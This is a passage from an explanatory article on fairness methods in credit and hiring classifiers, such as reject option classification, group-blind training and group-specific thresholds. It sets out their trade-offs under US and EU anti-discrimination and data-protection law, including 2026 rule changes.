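| 0.10 too low for women, 0.10 too high for men | 0.55, approve | 0.35, refuse | 0.65, approve | 0.45, refuse |
| Decision under reject option classification | approve | refuse | approve | refuse |

The rule matches all four corrected decisions only if the scores are too low for women and too high for men. If the scores are too low for women but not too high for men, there is good reason to approve the woman at 0.45 but none to refuse the man at 0.55.

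A bank with reliable repayment records can check whether its scores are accurate for both women and men by comparing how often women and men with the same score repaid. If the scores are wrong, the bank can correct them for each group and then apply one threshold to everybody. This uses group membership only to estimate each person's chance of repaying, and people with the same estimated chance get the same decision. If the labels are judgements, such as "suitable", the bank can't check the scores from its records alone and needs outside evidence.

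If the scores are accurate for both groups, the different decisions do not correct a mistake about either applicant. The bank would have to defend them as a way to reduce inequality between groups, for example because women's lower wages reflect discrimination by employers. But the man at 0.55 is then refused a loan because of discrimination he may have had no part in, while a man at 0.90 still gets one. The bank could approve the man at 0.55 by lowering only the women's threshold, though a man at 0.45 could still complain that a woman with his score got a loan.

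The argument also depends on identifying the disadvantaged group correctly. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, describe Asian students in the United States as both over-represented in higher education and discriminated against. A rule based only on admission rates would classify these students as advantaged and reject the borderline applicants among them.

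### Methods that do not use the attribute when deciding

Some methods use the protected attribute in training but not when assessing new applicants. Lipton and colleagues call them *disparate learning processes*. The finished model has no input for sex, which seems to answer the man's objection, but it can narrow the gap only by using other features related to sex.

If those features reveal everyone's sex exactly, a sufficiently flexible model can infer it and make the same decisions as a model given sex as an input. Lipton and colleagues argue that both models should then be equally suspect under the law. If the features reveal sex only partly, the model favours people who resemble women, whether or not they are women.

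Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with 2,000 fictitious job candidates. Women have 5 years of experience on average and men 11, and past hiring depended only on experience. Women also tend to have longer hair. Lipton and colleagues applied the method of Zafar and colleagues, which limits how strongly predictions vary with group membership. It brought the hiring rates of men and women close together by favouring candidates with long hair. Several women with more than 12 years of experience lost the job because their hair was short, and some men with little experience gained one because theirs was long. The original objection now applies between women, since two women with the same experience can get different decisions because one has hair more typical of a man.

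The hair-length example is artificial, but the same thing happened with real applications to a master's programme in computer science. The data covered about 9,000 applicants over 11 years, with almost equal admission rates for men and women. To imitate past discrimination, Lipton and colleagues changed the labels of 25% of the admitted women to rejections. They then trained a model with the same method and tested it on half of the applicants. It rejected 43 additional people compared with an ordinary model, including five women whose other features resembled those of men.

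*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that a model of this kind favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, and disadvantages those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. This could affect incentives, as a woman who wants to enter machine learning would face an additional obstacle because few women had done so before her. Lipton and colleagues note that developers also have an incentive to add features that predict sex but not performance, because these make it easier to close the gap.

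Group-specific thresholds avoid these effects within groups because they rank each group's members by score. Lipton and colleagues proved that, for any given approval rate in each group, no group-blind rule can be more accurate than such thresholds. The proof assumes that the bank knows each person's true probability of repaying, given their features and group. The best rule may therefore use sex twice, first to compute the score and then to choose the threshold.

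In the admissions data, the advantage at equal accuracy was small. The disparate impact ratio was 0.714 for the ordinary model, 0.776 for the group-blind method and 0.783 for the thresholds. But 0.776 was the most the group-blind method could achieve, whereas the thresholds could reach almost 1 with less than one further percentage point of accuracy lost. Lipton and colleagues repeated the comparison on five public data sets, setting the thresholds to match the group-blind method's accuracy:

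| Prediction | Ratio, ordinary model | Ratio, group-blind method | Ratio, group-specific thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Response to marketing | 0.82 | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| Credit card default | 0.88 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Employee leaves | 0.65 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Customer leaves | 0.49 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The group-blind method moved the ratio away from parity in two of the five cases. On the default data it also reduced accuracy from 82% to 74%, so the thresholds could easily do better. The last three rows predict events that are not benefits to the person, so they illustrate the mathematics more than the fairness of a decision. Lipton and colleagues also tested only one group-blind method, and it reaches its limit only approximately. Another might come closer to the thresholds, but Lipton and colleagues proved that it could not beat them.

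### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. *Disparate treatment* means intentionally treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, either openly or through a proxy, such as a literacy test for voters. *Disparate impact* means that an apparently neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. A single threshold for all applicants could have a disparate impact. A bank that sets thresholds of 0.4 for women and 0.6 for men treats applicants differently by sex, even if it does so to remove a disparate impact.

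In the *Civil Rights Act of 1991*, the US Congress set out how an applicant or employee can prove disparate impact in employment:

1. The person shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. According to the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, this generally requires statistical comparisons. If the parts of a decision process cannot be separated, a court may treat the process as one practice, which could matter for a classifier with hundreds of features.
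2. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. The person can also win by showing that there is a suitable alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt.

The same Act bans the most direct technical remedy. An employer may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, "use different cutoff scores", or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Methods in fairness toolkits do all of these things. The R package *fairmodels* adjusts scores, group-specific thresholds are different cut-offs, and reject option classification alters results. The ban contains no exception for helping a disadvantaged group. It does not mention classifiers, so a court may have to decide whether a score computed from a CV is an employment-related test, but an employer that assumed it is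 not would be taking a considerable risk. *Issues in Equity and Law*, published by National Academies Press, recounts that before the ban the US Departments of Labor and Justice disagreed about whether adjusting scores within groups was lawful and fair.

Even if the ban did not apply, other parts of the law would cause difficulties. The general prohibition in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* protects "any individual", so an employer cannot easily justify a man's loss by pointing to women's gains as a group. The 1991 Act makes it unlawful for sex to be even one of several motivating factors. The Act limits the remedies if the employer can show that it would have made the same decision anyway, but for a relabelled man the employer's own records would show the opposite. Business necessity is no defence against a claim of intentional discrimination, so proving that the thresholds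 were the most accurate way to reach parity would not help.

Under the 1991 Act, victims of intentional discrimination can receive compensatory and punitive damages, up to $300,000 per person for employers with more than 500 employees. Victims of disparate impact cannot receive these damages. An employer that replaces one cut-off with two may therefore exchange a smaller legal risk for a larger one.

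In April 2025, Executive Order 14281 told federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. But an executive order cannot repeal an act of Congress, so the 1991 rules still apply in private lawsuits.

### US credit law in 2026

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB amended that regulation in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), effective 21 July 2026. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the regulator has taken the position for the first time in nearly 50 years that the Act does not authorise liability for disparate impact. The law firm reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

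The rule also restricts *special purpose credit programs*, which let lenders lawfully consider group membership in order to offer credit to groups that have had less access to it. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies for these programs (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026).

The regulator no longer treats an unintended gap between groups as a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so a commercial bank has less reason to use reject option classification. The bank also has less legal freedom to use it, since refusing a man because of his sex is still disparate treatment.

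This could change again. In October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule, according to a press release from one of the organisations representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this was the second such lawsuit. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*).

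States can also set their own rules, as New Jersey did on disparate impact. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to block that rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). This is the sharpest form of the conflict between the two kinds of discrimination. But the argument is convincing only if lenders cannot narrow a gap by changing a rule that applies to everyone, such as a common threshold or a requirement that does little to predict repayment.

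### European Union law

EU law similarly distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. It also allows *positive action*, meaning specific measures to prevent or compensate for disadvantages. Article 5 of Directive 2000/43/EC, for example, lets member states keep or adopt such measures for disadvantages linked to racial or ethnic origin. National law therefore largely determines what a private bank may do.

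The European Court of Justice has ruled on cases much like that of two applicants with the same score. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically gave priority to women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because it allowed reasons specific to the individual man to outweigh the priority. Both cases concerned public employment, so they do not settle what a bank may do, but they suggest that a rule that always decides borderline cases by sex is harder to defend than one that lets a person consider each case. Reject option classification goes further than a tie-break, since it can approve a woman at 0.45 and refuse a man at 0.55.

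Using group membership also raises a separate question of data protection. The EU's AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a broader Article 4a. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. The new article also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. Including users matters for post-processing because a bank that buys its model from a vendor is a user and often cannot retrain it.

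The permission is exceptional and applies only where the processing is strictly necessary. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a* gives the conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects privacy with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
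- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

These conditions suit reweighing better than reject option classification. With reweighing, a bank can compute the weights from ethnicity data, train the model and then delete the data. Reject option classification needs the ethnicity of every new applicant for as long as the bank uses the method. The bank might delete each person's data after the decision, but it would still have to explain why using ethnicity at that stage was strictly necessary when other methods need it only in training.

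Article 4a applies to special categories of data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a bank that corrects only for sex or age does not need permission under Article 4a, though ordinary data protection rules still apply. Permission to process someone's ethnicity does not make it lawful to refuse them a loan because of it.

### Situational rejection as evidence in court

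Kamiran and colleagues recommend situational rejection to banks that may have to defend their decisions. They also claim that its comparison with similar people of the other sex can provide evidence of discrimination in court. The method is much better suited to providing this evidence than to defending a bank.

A woman who sues a bank might benefit from evidence that it approved most men with similar records. The search for similar people is enough to provide this evidence, and relabelling new applicants would not help her case. She would still have to defend the choice of features and the number of neighbours used in the search.

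A bank that uses the method to defend itself faces the opposite problem, because its own records would document disparate treatment. If it refuses a man because most similar women were refused, its records show that the program used his sex to choose whom to compare him with, and that the comparison changed the result. In an employment case, this would be strong evidence that sex was a motivating factor.

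Kamiran and colleagues write that the law forbids using sensitive attributes in learning and prediction, yet their methods use those attributes immediately after prediction to change the label. The 1991 ban on altering test results shows that acting after the prediction does not necessarily avoid the law, although separating the two steps makes sense in a computer program. Their experiments measured accuracy, discrimination and running time, so they are not evidence of how a court would respond.

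### When the group is unknown

Many banks do not know an applicant's group or are not allowed to ask. One option is to infer it from other features, as the method of Chen, Klochkov and Liu does. These guesses can vary greatly in quality. In the admissions data of Lipton and colleagues, a model that predicted applicants' sex had an AUC of only 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men are in the critical region and the bank guesses the sex of 80% of each group correctly. Reject option classification then approves 80 women and 20 men. It refuses the other 20 women because the bank took them for men, even though some of them scored above 0.5 and would have got a loan without the correction. Inferring sex is also unlikely to solve the legal problem, since the bank would still be deciding on the basis of sex.

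Using the attribute only in training avoids the guessing, but not the unequal effects within groups.

A bank can also use group data to choose one rule for everybody. For the twelve applicants from the earlier example, a common threshold of 0.40 closes the gap without refusing any more men, and no one has to state their sex.

This works because three women but no men have scores between 0.40 and 0.50. In the example with 200 women and 800 men, whose scores are spread evenly over different ranges, every common threshold from 0.2 to 0.8 leaves the same gap of 25 percentage points. In that case, the bank would have to look for different features or a different model. In US employment law, such a search could also reveal the alternative practice that a plaintiff might otherwise propose in court.

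To compare such rules, the bank needs group data for at least a sample of people, perhaps from a voluntary survey. Without any group data, it can still send every uncertain case to a loan officer, but it cannot tell whether the officer's decisions narrow or widen the gap.
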